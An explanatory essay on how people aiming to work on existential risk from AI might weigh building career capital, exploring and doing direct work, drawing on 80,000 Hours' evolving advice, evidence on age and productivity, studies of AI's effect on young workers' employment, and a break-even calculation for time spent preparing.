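# Career capital and early career planning for work on existential risk

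## The choice between preparing, exploring and contributing

People who want their work to reduce existential risk, especially from artificial intelligence, must decide early how to divide a few years between preparing, finding out what suits them, and doing the work. The advice available to them is a small literature of guides, blog posts and surveys, most of it from organisations that work on these risks. Its recommendations have changed more than once since 2015.

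A hypothetical computer science student with one year left of her degree could finish it and perhaps go on to a doctorate. She could take an ordinary software job, where she would learn to build things with other people and could save some money. Or she could apply now for jobs and training places in AI safety, before she has much of a track record. The degree and the software job would both add to her *career capital*, which means the skills, contacts, savings and anything else she accumulates that put her in a better position to contribute later. A job in AI safety would be *direct work*, which itself aims to reduce a risk. She also doesn't know yet whether research suits her, which is a reason for *exploration*, which means trying or studying several options before committing to one. For example, she could spend one summer in a research group and another in a government office.

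Preparing, exploring and contributing compete for the same years, but they can overlap. A good research job can teach more than another year of courses, and an internship can serve all three purposes. The conflict is serious when the best training available is unrelated to the risk, or when testing a path takes years.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice to people who want to do good, describes three cases in *Career capital*, a chapter of its online guide. Kate went straight from university to a nonprofit, soon stopped advancing, spent several years in the corporate sector, and thinks she would have got further by starting there. Lauren Kuhns began a psychology PhD despite her doubts, disliked it, and found it little help in the jobs she wanted. Daniel Ziegler, just out of college, asked a leading researcher at OpenAI how to get into technical AI safety, spent six weeks studying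 and coding with a housemate, and got a job on OpenAI's safety team. 80,000 Hours chose these cases to illustrate its advice, so they show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are, and nobody has counted the people who put in the same six weeks and didn't get a job.

### The risks and the kinds of work

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing great harm, either through misuse or by pursuing aims that nobody intended. In 2023, 80,000 Hours gave the effect on future generations as its main reason for putting existential risk first. Someone who gives less weight to people not yet born can still care about existential risk because it threatens everyone now alive, but they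 have a weaker case for ranking it above, say, global health.

Technical researchers study how AI models behave, how to make them behave as intended, and how to notice when they do not. Policy work includes legal research, lobbying and writing the internal rules of AI companies. Communications covers journalism, media work and individual writing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 overview of hiring in the field, defines operations as the back end of an organisation (contracts, salaries, recruitment). It defines fieldbuilding as attracting and training newcomers, matching them with employers, advising donors and improving coordination between organisations.

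Sources disagree about how open these jobs are to outsiders. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi, a host of its podcast, in May 2026 that many organisations name operations as their worst shortage. He said that anyone with business experience might have the skills, and that people can move into such roles within a couple of months. The 2026 overview is less encouraging. It agrees that finance and legal staff can come from anywhere, but reports that programme managers usually need to know the field already. It also describes its author's own route into fieldbuilding as long and bumpy, including a six-month full-time fellowship. An ordinary job might therefore prepare the student fairly well for operations without giving her enough of the context that many employers want.

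### Expected value and the margin

Much of the advice rests on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the student gives herself a 1 in 10 chance of a research post and values the work she would do there at 100 units. Going straight into the software job and donating part of her pay is worth 6. If the research attempt fails, she takes the software job a year late, which is worth 5. The attempt then has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, more than twice that of the safe option. But this result depends on her chance of success, which she is badly placed to estimate. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected value of the attempt falls to 5.95, and going straight into the software job is slightly better.

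She might also ask why the average should matter to her when she gets the bad outcome in nine cases out of ten. The usual reply is that many people work on the same problem, so some people's successes make up for others' failures, and each person can take more risk than they would if only their own comfort were at stake. But she would still need to pay her rent if her own attempt failed.

Thinking at the margin means asking what one more person or pound would add, given what is already there. If twenty researchers each lose one day of a five-day week to paperwork, together they do 80 days of research a week. A twenty-first researcher would raise that to 84, while an operations manager who took over all the paperwork would raise it to 100. The same reasoning applies to the student's own application. If the group would otherwise hire someone nearly as good, her *counterfactual impact*, the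 difference she makes compared with what would have happened without her, is only the gap between what the two of them would achieve in the job, plus whatever the other candidate goes on to do instead.

### How the advice changed

80,000 Hours takes its name from the number of hours in an average career. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. It became independent of its parent charity only in April 2025, according to its own review of its recent work. It runs a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advising alongside the written guide, which it aims mainly at people aged 18 to 24 in rich English-speaking countries.

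In its early years, 80,000 Hours stressed *flexible* career capital, the kind that is useful in many lines of work. Its *New in-depth profile on management consulting* (2015) recommended consulting to people with strong academic records and no settled plan, partly because it keeps options open. The reasoning is that a 22-year-old does not know which problem will look most pressing in ten years or what she will be good at, so she should acquire skills that will be useful whatever the answers are.

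The organisation had doubts about how readers interpreted this. *Are our most engaged readers overweighting career capital?*, an early post on its site, warned that two serious options rarely differ more than twofold in career capital, while their immediate impact may differ tenfold. Those figures were one adviser's impression and leave out how long each benefit lasts, but they explain why the flexible option might be the worse choice even for a beginner.

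By its December 2017 review, 80,000 Hours considered its emphasis on flexibility a mistake. According to *Our mistakes*, engaged readers were heading for consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups, which 80,000 Hours thought were rarely the best first steps towards the problems it ranked highest. It now thought that people who already know which problem to work on usually gain more from career capital specific to that path, and that jobs with immediate impact often provide it. It made an exception for people who are very unsure what to aim for. The correction was slow to reach readers. Staff drafted two long articles during 2018 but published neither, and the old page continued to misrepresent the organisation's views until someone added a note at the top, which 80,000 Hours says should have happened a year earlier.

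80,000 Hours replaced the guide in 2019 with a more serious series of articles. It then found that readers who changed career were more likely to have used the old guide, and relaunched it in 2023. The new version replaced the claim that failing to gain transferable capital is a mistake with the plainer aim of getting good at something useful.

80,000 Hours had ranked AI first on its list of problems since 2016. In March 2025 it announced, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that it would put its new effort into careers bearing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most human work, which it thought companies could plausibly build by 2030. It would do little or no new research on other careers. The edition of its guide that Penguin published as a book in May 2026 only partly reflects this change. Todd's *I'm publishing a book* lists new chapters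 on the skills that will gain value as AI advances and on the most pressing AI risks, along with revised advice on career capital and job hunting. But the book keeps the old structure, and 80,000 Hours still calls it "cause-agnostic", meaning that it does not assume a reader will work on AI. When people suggested reducing the number of hours in the title, the organisation replied that it does not regard forecasts that AGI will arrive soon as certain. It currently advises that building career capital should normally come first at the start of a career, but that spending years collecting generic credentials is also a mistake.

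### Money, people or skills

Early effective altruism centred on donations, and its most distinctive career was *earning to give*, taking a well-paid job to give much of the pay away. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) called the focus on money one of the community's more serious mistakes. It proposed that a cause lacks a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would produce much more progress than a donation the size of the salary. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million to AI safety, and the foundation Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it estimated was what the remaining good proposals needed. 80,000 Hours had also asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would trade for one especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions.

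Those professors were estimating the value of an exceptional colleague, but many readers took "talent" to mean any able graduate. In November 2018, 80,000 Hours tried to correct this with *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*. It now argued that fields lack people with specific skills, such as machine learning researchers who understand safety or people who can run a nonprofit with fewer than fifty staff. Fewer people can meet a narrower need, so a shortage may be evidence that most applicants will not get the job. *The career and the community*, a blog post from March 2019, objected that "skills" would also mislead people, because networks and credentials often matter as much. It urged most effective altruists to spend their first few years building career capital rather than trying to do good immediately. The post guessed that a new graduate takes between six months and two years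 to become a net benefit to an employer, but called the guess very uninformed.

By 2026, the complaint had shifted to a shortage of more senior people. MATS, which pairs newcomers with research mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found plenty of promising juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Employers who can't spare the time to supervise hire only people who need little supervision.

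Funders report that they are short of grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), lukeprog wrote on behalf of an AI team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) that expected to direct about $1 billion from its main donor to AI work that year. He warned that without more staff to find and vet projects, millions of dollars would go unspent for another year. The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million. lukeprog answered that some such groups want other donors, some fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, and some are waiting in a queue that nobody has time to work through. If the queue is the reason, both are right, because applicants go without money when the funder lacks the staff to assess them. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had roughly 1,400 full-time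 workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, and doubted that this was too few grantmakers. A Coefficient Giving employee countered that much of the job is creating new organisations, which a count of current workers cannot capture.

The student needs to know what the field will lack once she is ready, but each of these claims describes its needs at a particular time. In 2018, 80,000 Hours advised people investing in career capital to look 5 to 20 years ahead. It noted that jobs that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were already attracting more good applicants than employers could tell apart. The organisations that MATS interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI takes over that work. If they are right, a doctorate that mainly trains her to run other people's experiments could lose much of its value before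 she finishes.

### Who gives the advice

80,000 Hours is the dominant source of career advice on existential risk. Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers advise people on other problems as well, BlueDot runs introductory courses on AI safety, and funders, training programmes and employers publish their own appeals. Nearly all of these organisations believe what they write, but they all also benefit when people act on it.

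80,000 Hours has long measured its success by the number and value of the career plans it changes. In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, interviewed some of the people behind its best results and estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. The organisation also recruits for itself. Its page for Todd's May 2026 interview promoted his book and advertised jobs at 80,000 Hours. To its credit, it published Cotra's finding along with its other errors, which few careers services do.

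MATS concluded from its interviews that programmes like its own play a crucial role in hiring, and in its report it thanks the donors who fund them, including Coefficient Giving. That is a reason to look for findings less favourable to such programmes. The report has at least one, which is that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision.

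Employers have the most obvious interest in a student's choice. *The career and the community* describes how each organisation wants as many applicants as possible, the large number of applications makes the jobs look more desirable, and the people who hand out money and advice often hold such jobs themselves. Universities and consulting firms also have their own reasons for recruiting the same student, so she would still get self-interested advice if she ignored the field's advisers. Alexander said that he no longer urges suitable friends to apply when an organisation pleads for people, because too many able applicants had put in the effort only to learn that the employer wanted someone else. As a partial remedy, 80,000 Hours had proposed in 2018 that organisations publish how many people apply for each post they fill.

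## What career capital is and how it grows

Career capital consists of resources that a person builds up over years and draws on later. 80,000 Hours' current guide divides it into five components and treats skills and knowledge as the most important. The guide's chapter *Which jobs best advance your career?* describes how two people built theirs. Bilal Chughtai left a cosmology PhD after a week, took a job that would improve his programming and studied machine learning on the side. After a series of fellowships, he joined DeepMind to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Elena relied more on the second component, connections. She was a student with a technical degree and little experience when she drove to Washington for the summer, slept on a friend's sofa and met everyone she could in pandemic policy. One meeting led to an internship, and at 21 she was working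 on pandemic prevention at the White House.

Credentials are whatever proves ability to an employer, and they need not be degrees. Jeffrey Ding, for example, became known by translating Chinese articles about AI for a newsletter that reached 17,000 subscribers. Character includes honesty and judgement. A biosecurity laboratory needs people it can trust not to publish a method for making a virus more dangerous. The last component is *runway*, which is how long a person could live on savings without an income. An engineer with a year's living costs in the bank can spend six months on an unpaid AI safety project, which someone in debt probably can't.

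### Where the idea comes from

80,000 Hours credits the term "career capital" to *So Good They Can't Ignore You*, a 2012 book by the computer scientist Cal Newport about how to have a satisfying career. Newport meant rare and valuable skills, which a worker can exchange for the things that make a job good, such as control over their own time. 80,000 Hours kept his view that skill comes first, but broadened the term to include more than skills and applied it to helping other people as well as oneself.

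In 1994 the careers researchers Robert DeFillippi and Michael Arthur described three competencies that people carry from one employer to the next: knowing why (motivation and identity), knowing how (skills) and knowing whom (contacts). Arthur and others were calling these career capital about a decade before Newport's book. The three competencies leave out savings but include motivation, which 80,000 Hours does not list separately. Omitting motivation matters for someone who plans to spend years preparing, because she will need to want to do the work when she finishes.

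The economists' term *human capital* is narrower than career capital. It covers the knowledge and abilities that make a worker more productive, so it normally excludes contacts and savings, and a certificate matters only as a sign of what its holder can do. But employers may pay for the certificate itself. 80,000 Hours cites the economist Bryan Caplan's estimate that the final year of an American degree raises earnings by roughly 30%, compared with about 6% for each of the first three years, although students probably don't learn five times as much in their last year. Some of the difference may arise because people who finish differ from people who drop out, but Caplan's figures are still a reason for the student with one year left to complete her degree.

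The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used "capital" more broadly, to cover money, useful relationships, and the manners, knowledge and qualifications he called cultural capital. He studied how people convert one form into another and how families pass on their advantages. 80,000 Hours focuses on what readers should acquire next and says less about what they start with. Elena's summer in Washington depended on having a car, a friend's sofa to sleep on and no need to earn money over the holidays. The same plan would have cost a student without these advantages far more.

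### General and specific capital

The economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which does so only at the firm that provides it. He argued that a firm has little reason to pay for general training, because the worker can take the skills elsewhere, so workers pay for it by accepting lower wages while they learn.

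80,000 Hours makes a different distinction, between the flexible capital it once stressed and capital specific to one path. Knowing how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities is general in Becker's sense, since companies, nonprofits and government institutes all employ people to do it, but fairly specific in 80,000 Hours' sense, since it would be little help in running a vaccine stockpile.

Some kinds of career capital transfer more easily in one direction than the other. As 80,000 Hours points out, a mathematician can move into economics, biology or machine learning more easily than people from those fields can move into mathematics. This is a reason for someone who is undecided to study a foundational, quantitative subject. It is a weaker argument for taking a general job, because a job that helps a little with every path is rarely the best preparation for any one of them. For example,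 80,000 Hours thinks a would-be founder learns more at a start-up than at a large consulting firm, which mostly prepares people to work in large corporations.

### Why the components cannot be added up

In a 2022 critique, Adekoya, Tan and Michael B agreed that career capital is a useful idea but objected that nobody has defined a unit for it. Money can buy almost anything on sale, whereas a law degree, a friend in a ministry and six months' savings each open some opportunities but not others. The critics considered counting the opportunities that a person's capital opens, or rating them by impact or safety, but found no satisfactory measure.

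The components of career capital also depend on each other. A well-placed friend can do little to help someone who has no work to show, and enough savings to live on for a year are more useful to someone who already knows how she would use the year.

Adekoya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing specific options by how they differ. In their example, job A is better than job B because it has more immediate impact, and better than job C because it builds more career capital. If A is unavailable, the choice between B, which builds more capital, and C, which has more immediate impact, depends on how much future impact B's extra capital will produce.

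Suppose, for illustration, that two years in the software job would give the student a 20% chance of a research post in AI safety and a 60% chance of an operations post, while two years as a research assistant would make the chances 40% and 20%. If she values the research post at 10 units a year and the operations post at 4, the software job has an expected value of 4.4 units and the assistantship 4.8. If she values the operations post at 6, the figures become 5.6 and 5.2, and the software job comes out ahead. Each job gives her the same skills and contacts in both cases. The totals measure expected impact, and she can't rank the two jobs by career capital without first deciding what the later posts are worth. The early warning on 80,000 Hours' site that serious options rarely differ more than twofold in career capital seems to assume a scale that is independent of those values, and no such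 scale exists.

In practice she won't know these probabilities, as Adekoya and colleagues acknowledge. They see the exercise as a way to make people look closely at what a job or degree leads to, for instance by interviewing people who have done it. They also note that people can build some capital while giving up almost nothing. A student who has to write a thesis anyway can choose a useful topic, and someone in an ordinary job can take on a relevant side project.

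They add that when an outside company trains someone who later moves to work on existential risk, the company has paid part of the cost of training. If Becker is right, this saving is smaller than it looks, at least for general skills, because the trainee has already paid through lower wages.

### How earnings change with age

The case for building career capital depends on people becoming much more productive with time. According to 80,000 Hours, output rises two- to fivefold as people advance along a career path, and most people have their greatest impact in middle age. Much of the evidence it gives for this comes from data on pay.

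*What Do Data on Millions of U.S. Workers Reveal About Lifecycle Earnings* (Guvenen, Karahan and colleagues, 2021) uses a 10% sample of American men's social security records. Its analysis of whole careers covers men born between 1951 and 1957 who worked for at least 15 years, ranked by lifetime earnings. A pooled estimate gives average earnings growth of 150% between the ages of 25 and 55. (80,000 Hours quotes 127% from the same study.) Men in the middle of the ranking gained only about 60%. Earnings multiplied by 4.8 at the 95th percentile and by almost 28 in the top 1%, but fell in roughly the bottom fifth.

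The average therefore describes few people well. Part of the pattern comes from the method, as Guvenen and colleagues acknowledge, because fast earnings growth helps put a man near the top of a ranking by lifetime earnings. The student can't predict her own prospects without knowing which group she will end up in. 80,000 Hours' range of two to five is about right for ambitious graduates if they resemble the top tenth, but much too high if they resemble the median worker.

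Earnings grew fastest early in careers in American survey data that 80,000 Hours cites. They rose by about 3.3% a year between the ages of 25 and 34, 1.9% between 35 and 44, and 0.1% between 45 and 54. Compounded over ten years, that is about 38%, 21% and 1%. If pay tracks ability even roughly, people gain more ability in their first decade of work than in the next two combined, which is the best argument in these figures for taking an early job seriously as training.

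Pay may not track ability closely, however. Adekoya and colleagues suggest that much of the rise in pay could reflect hierarchy and custom. Many employers pay by grade and promote partly by length of service, and a manager's salary depends partly on the size of the team. In the 2023–2024 US Congress, people in their sixties were more than four times as likely to hold a seat as people in their thirties. Reaching office takes time, so this gap doesn't measure a difference in legislative ability.

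### Achievement and age

Studies of scientists, artists and founders avoid the problem with pay by counting works or successes. In *Age and outstanding achievement*, Simonton (1988) reviewed about a century of such research. In lyric poetry, pure mathematics and theoretical physics, output typically peaks around the early thirties or earlier and later drops to less than a quarter of its maximum. In history, philosophy and medicine, output peaks in the late forties or fifties and declines little afterwards. In many other fields, it peaks at around 40.

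These ages also change over time. In a 2014 review quoted by 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Jones and colleagues found that scientists at the end of the twentieth century were on average six years older when they did their Nobel-winning work than laureates at its beginning. Adekoya and colleagues cite a mean age of 37 for physics prizes awarded between 1901 and 2008 as evidence that people can make major contributions fairly young.

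For software start-ups, a common example of youthful success, 80,000 Hours relies on work by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues. They found that the average founder was 40, and that a 50-year-old founder was about twice as likely as a 30-year-old to successfully sell the company or take it public. Older founders may have better judgement, but they also have more savings and contacts, and some may have waited until they had an unusually good idea. Savings and contacts count as career capital under 80,000 Hours' definition, so the finding supports its broad concept of career capital better than it supports the claim that skill keeps growing for decades.

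Simonton warned that age curves can mislead. If researchers pool people whose careers differed in length, the average curve may not match any individual's. Competition also changes during a person's life, so the same quality of work may earn less notice at 60 than at 30. The histories of Nobel laureates and well-known novelists are also a limited guide for beginners, because they describe people who succeeded and provide little information about those who trained for as long and achieved nothing remarkable.

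More seriously, output could rise with age even if people learned nothing. Hambrick (1998) summarised Simonton's 1997 model, in which each person starts with a fixed amount of creative potential, turns it into ideas at a rate *a*, and turns those ideas into finished works at a rate *b*. Output *t* years into a career is then proportional to e^(−at) − e^(−bt). It starts at zero, because nothing is finished yet, and peaks after ln(b/a)/(b − a) years. With illustrative rates of 4% and 5% a year, the peak comes after about 22 years, although nobody in the model has become more skilled. Simonton also held that, after initial training, a given work's chance of success changes little over a career, so the people who produce the most also succeed the most. On this view, the student should start producing research early. But output in the model depends on years since the career began, so going into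 research at 30 would mostly delay her output, including its peak.

Neither account has been shown to hold for the jobs she is considering. Simonton was explaining creative work, and we can infer little from his model about how quickly someone learns to manage a team or negotiate with a government.

### The dispute over deliberate practice

Deliberate practice means focused exercises aimed at a person's weaknesses, with prompt feedback, usually from a teacher. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson studied experts for some thirty years and reported finding no convincing case of extraordinary ability without long and intense practice. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his work, reaching a world-class level in music, chess or science usually takes 10 to 30 years.

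Brooke Macnamara and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2014 and found that practice explained much less than many readers of Ericsson expected. It accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance between people in games such as chess, and around 1% or less in the professions. Ericsson replied that few professionals practise deliberately, so studies of them had mostly measured something other than deliberate practice.

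The two positions are partly compatible. Practice may be necessary for excellence but explain little of the difference between people who have all had plenty of it. But Ericsson's reply suggests that time in an ordinary job may not be enough to build skill. If most professionals don't practise in his sense, five years of routine work may add much less skill than five years with a demanding mentor. On both views, the student should ask who will review her work and how often, because she can't learn this from a job title.

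### Applying the evidence to a beginner in AI safety

None of these studies followed people in AI safety. They covered established fields, where newcomers may need a decade to learn what others already know. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that practice may matter less where conditions change quickly, and that people can reach the front of a new field faster because there is less to learn. Daniel Ziegler, for example, studied for six weeks before joining OpenAI's safety team.

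Some jobs take a long time to learn even though the reading list is short. For the senior supervisors whom MATS found to be scarce, the studies of founders are more relevant than the early peak of mathematicians. Someone who wants to write experimental code can probably contribute soon after learning the tools, but someone who hopes to run an organisation has more reason to expect her value to keep rising into her forties. *Personal fit*, meaning how well someone is likely to do the work compared with others who might do it, can matter more than either pattern.

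People who read these averages as thresholds also underrate how much time they have. Someone whose work peaks at 40 can still do useful work at 25. The evidence supports comparing how much two jobs would teach, but not treating the first fifteen years of a career as only preparation.

### Which skills AI makes more or less valuable

Skills can lose value while a person is still building them. In his May 2026 interview with Qureshi, Todd listed features that should make a skill more valuable as AI improves: it is hard to automate fully, as with messy judgement or complex physical work; it complements AI, as when an engineer checks code that a model has written; and it produces things that people would buy much more of if they were cheaper, or that customers want a human to provide.

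Todd's main example was radiology. Forecasters expected AI to replace radiologists, but employment in the profession has risen. Todd's explanation is that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images. If AI halves that time, they can handle about 20% more work, and hospitals may want to hire more of them. Cash machines similarly halved the staff each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers grew for twenty years until people began banking on their phones. Todd expects many jobs to follow this pattern, with pay rising while automation is partial and a decline once it is nearly complete.

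A skill's current value matters, as well as whether that value is rising or falling. Todd doubts that a student who could go into consulting should become a plumber, because the gap in pay is still large and could take many years to close. He would instead look for white-collar work that involves more management or dealing with people.

This reasoning is about whole occupations, but beginners do only part of the work. If AI takes over the simpler tasks firms used to give new graduates, experienced staff may benefit while newcomers struggle to enter the occupation.

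### The evidence on entry-level jobs

The largest study of this question is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that were in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could do or speed up, and tracked employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

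Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no economy-wide loss of jobs. Young people in exposed jobs were not leaving them at a higher rate than others, so the gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer newcomers. Base pay hardly changed.

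Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude carry out tasks for them, but employment was flat or rising, especially for older staff, where people mostly use it to assist their own work. The researchers suggest that AI substitutes for codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, and complements tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. The evidence for substitution is weaker. Once they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the link between codified knowledge and slow hiring of the young was no longer statistically significant, while the link between tacit knowledge and growth among experienced workers remained so.

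The authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. When they control for education, their estimate of how far the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen behind the least exposed drops from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else could have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI could be hurting them by replacing what they have learned. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the results, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

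Public data partly support this. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government records to the end of 2025 to compare young and older workers in exposed and other industries. Young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% relative to the comparison groups. A household survey running to September 2026 showed a relative fall of about 12%. However, the number of young people in exposed occupations had barely changed, and the survey estimate almost disappeared when the data were weighted differently.

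Meng and Chen also applied the same method to the periods after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, before generative AI, and found relative declines of about 15% and 18%. Young workers in these industries evidently do badly when hiring slows for any reason. The recent episode differs in that employment of older workers in the exposed industries seems to have held up or grown, whereas it fell in both earlier periods. This could be because AI is replacing beginners, or because cautious firms are keeping the staff they have and not recruiting.

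Studies of individual firms disagree too. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which surveys this research, cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's finding that firms adopting AI slowed their junior hiring. Meng and Chen cite Danish research that found no early-career decline specific to workplaces that adopted AI, and another study in which firms that adopted an AI coding assistant hired more entry-level software engineers. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent American graduates' unemployment in June, July or August 2026. Graduates who can't get jobs exposed to AI may be taking other ones, in which case both this result and the payroll figures could be correct.

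The trend also varies among beginners. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly tracker of the payroll data, last updated on October 21, employment had grown more for home health aides aged 22 to 25 than for any older group. Their work is physical and personal, and AI can do little of it.

The student's immediate risk is that the ordinary software job will be harder to get than it was for people a few years ahead of her, so their advice may be out of date. If she gets one, what she learns may depend on how the team uses AI. She could spend two years passing tasks to a model and accepting the results, or finding its mistakes with an experienced engineer who explains why they matter. The second job would give her far more of the tacit knowledge that seems to be holding its value, and she can ask at the interview which kind of job it is.

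## Opportunity cost and the break-even point of preparation

A year of training can teach a student a great deal and still be a mistake if she could have done something better with the year. The *opportunity cost* of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up. Only the best alternative counts, because she could not have taken them all. If she spends a year on a master's degree, she might give up a year of direct work, a year's salary and the donations she could have made from it, or better training elsewhere. Whichever of these she values most is the opportunity cost, and tuition is an additional cost.

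The opportunity cost of the degree also depends on which jobs she could actually have gotten. If no AI safety group would hire her this year, she gives up no direct work by studying. If a group would hire her but has another applicant nearly as good, less direct work is lost than it seems, because the other applicant would do the job nearly as well.

Going straight into direct work has an opportunity cost too, because it can mean giving up faster growth later on. Suppose someone joins a small nonprofit where nobody has time to teach her. She does some good at once, but she may be a little less useful in every later year than she would have been after proper training. This loss is easy to overlook because it is spread over the rest of her career, and its size depends on how many years she has left to work.

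### The break-even rule

A simple calculation puts the two costs on the same scale. Count a year of the student's direct work at her present ability as 1 unit. Let *T* be her *time horizon*, the number of years in which her work can still affect the outcome she cares about. If she starts now, she produces *T* units. If she first prepares for *d* years, and this raises her yearly output by a share *b*, she produces (1 + *b*)(*T* − *d*). Preparation pays off if

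(1 + *b*)(*T* − *d*) > *T*, or equivalently *b* > *d*/(*T* − *d*).

The current 80,000 Hours guide gives an example with a horizon of only five years. Someone who spends one year becoming 30% more productive for the next four comes out ahead, "roughly speaking". They produce 1.3 × 4 = 5.2 units of work with the preparation and 5 without it. The margin is small, since the break-even gain is 25%.

The gain needed at other horizons follows from the same formula:

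| Time horizon | 1 year of preparation | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 200% | never pays |
| 5 years | 25% | 67% | never pays |
| 10 years | 11% | 25% | 100% |
| 20 years | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| 40 years | 3% | 5% | 14% |

The gain in output needed to break even depends only on the ratio of *d* to *T*. Preparation that takes a fifth of the horizon has to raise output by a quarter, whether that means one year in five or two in ten. If she has forty years ahead of her, almost any competent training will meet the threshold. With a five-year horizon, a second year of preparation raises the required gain from 25% to 67%, so she should be much more suspicious of the second year than of the first.

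To support its example, 80,000 Hours notes that people who finish college earn around 50% more than people who stop after high school. But a degree takes about four years. Over a five-year horizon, someone who started one would produce 1.5 units instead of 5, and a 50% gain from four years of study breaks even only at a horizon of twelve years. The student has already spent most of those years, so she only has to decide whether to complete the last one. If finishing raised her output by 30%, roughly Caplan's estimate for the effect of the final year on earnings, she would produce more by finishing at any horizon longer than about four years and four months. It is unclear how much an AI safety group would care about the certificate.

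The rule gives a year of preparation no value in itself, which undervalues a paid job. If the student took the software job and her donations did a fifth as much good as a year of direct work, she would give up 0.8 units instead of 1, and the gain she needs over five years would fall from 25% to 20%.

### Growth on the direct path

The rule is too generous to preparation in another respect, because it treats the person who starts work at once as if she never improved. Call the share by which a year of direct work would have raised her output *c*. The year of preparation then pays off only if its *extra* gain is large enough:

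*b* − *c* > 1/(*T* − 1).

(With longer preparation the bar is slightly higher still, because her output on the direct path would have been growing throughout the years she gives up.)

People at this age improve quickly whatever they do. In the American survey data that 80,000 Hours cites, the earnings of workers with bachelor's degrees grew by 9.2% a year between the ages of 18 and 24. Some of that growth must come from students leaving part-time jobs for graduate ones, so it probably overstates how much people learn from a year of ordinary work. If we take the 9.2% at face value, the break-even gain in the five-year example rises from 25% to about 34%. A year of preparation that made the student 30% better than she is today would then yield 5.2 units, less than the roughly 5.4 she would produce by starting work now.

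80,000 Hours tells readers to compare the career capital they would gain from a detour with what they would gain on the direct path. If its 30% figure already means 30% better than the person would otherwise have been, the original calculation is right. But people who describe what a course or job did for them usually compare themselves with who they were when they started, which makes every option look better than it is.

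If her output grows each year, she also loses her most productive year by starting late, not her first. Suppose she would produce 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 units over five years on the direct path. If she starts a year late having learned nothing, she produces 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 units in the remaining four years, so she loses 1.4 units rather than 1.0. The guide makes the same point about people who get stuck in a job, who reach their peak later as well as losing the time.

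The break-even point also depends on how long the lead lasts. A 25-point lead makes up for the lost year if it lasts four years, but the lead has to be 50 points if colleagues who started earlier catch up after two years. A certificate that helps her get a first job and then no longer matters may give her only a short lead. The lead from management experience may last longer, especially if her colleagues have no other way to get that experience.

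### Horizons, and years that matter more than others

Retirement sets the outer limit on *T*, which is why 80,000 Hours tells younger people to invest more. Someone who learns public speaking at 22 can use it for decades. The problem she works on can set a shorter limit. In global health and climate change, other people gradually take the best opportunities, but 80,000 Hours thinks this happens slowly enough that a decade of preparation could still be justified. If AI transforms the world within five years, the horizon is much shorter, though few people can be confident about whether it will.

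80,000 Hours acknowledges in a note that a single horizon is a simplification, because some years may offer more chances to help than others. The rule can account for this by weighting each year by how much a unit of work in it would achieve. The gain needed to break even is then the total weight of the years given up divided by the total weight of the years that remain. Over five years, spending the first year on preparation requires a gain of 1/6, or about 17%, if the last year counts three times as much as each of the others, and 75% if the first year does.

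This matters for AI because the guide expects the most important moments to come when companies deploy truly advanced systems or governments sign key treaties. It advises people to get into the best position they can before then. A short horizon can therefore still favour preparation, if the preparation ends in time. Someone who is two years into a doctorate when a key treaty is negotiated will have spent the most important years training.

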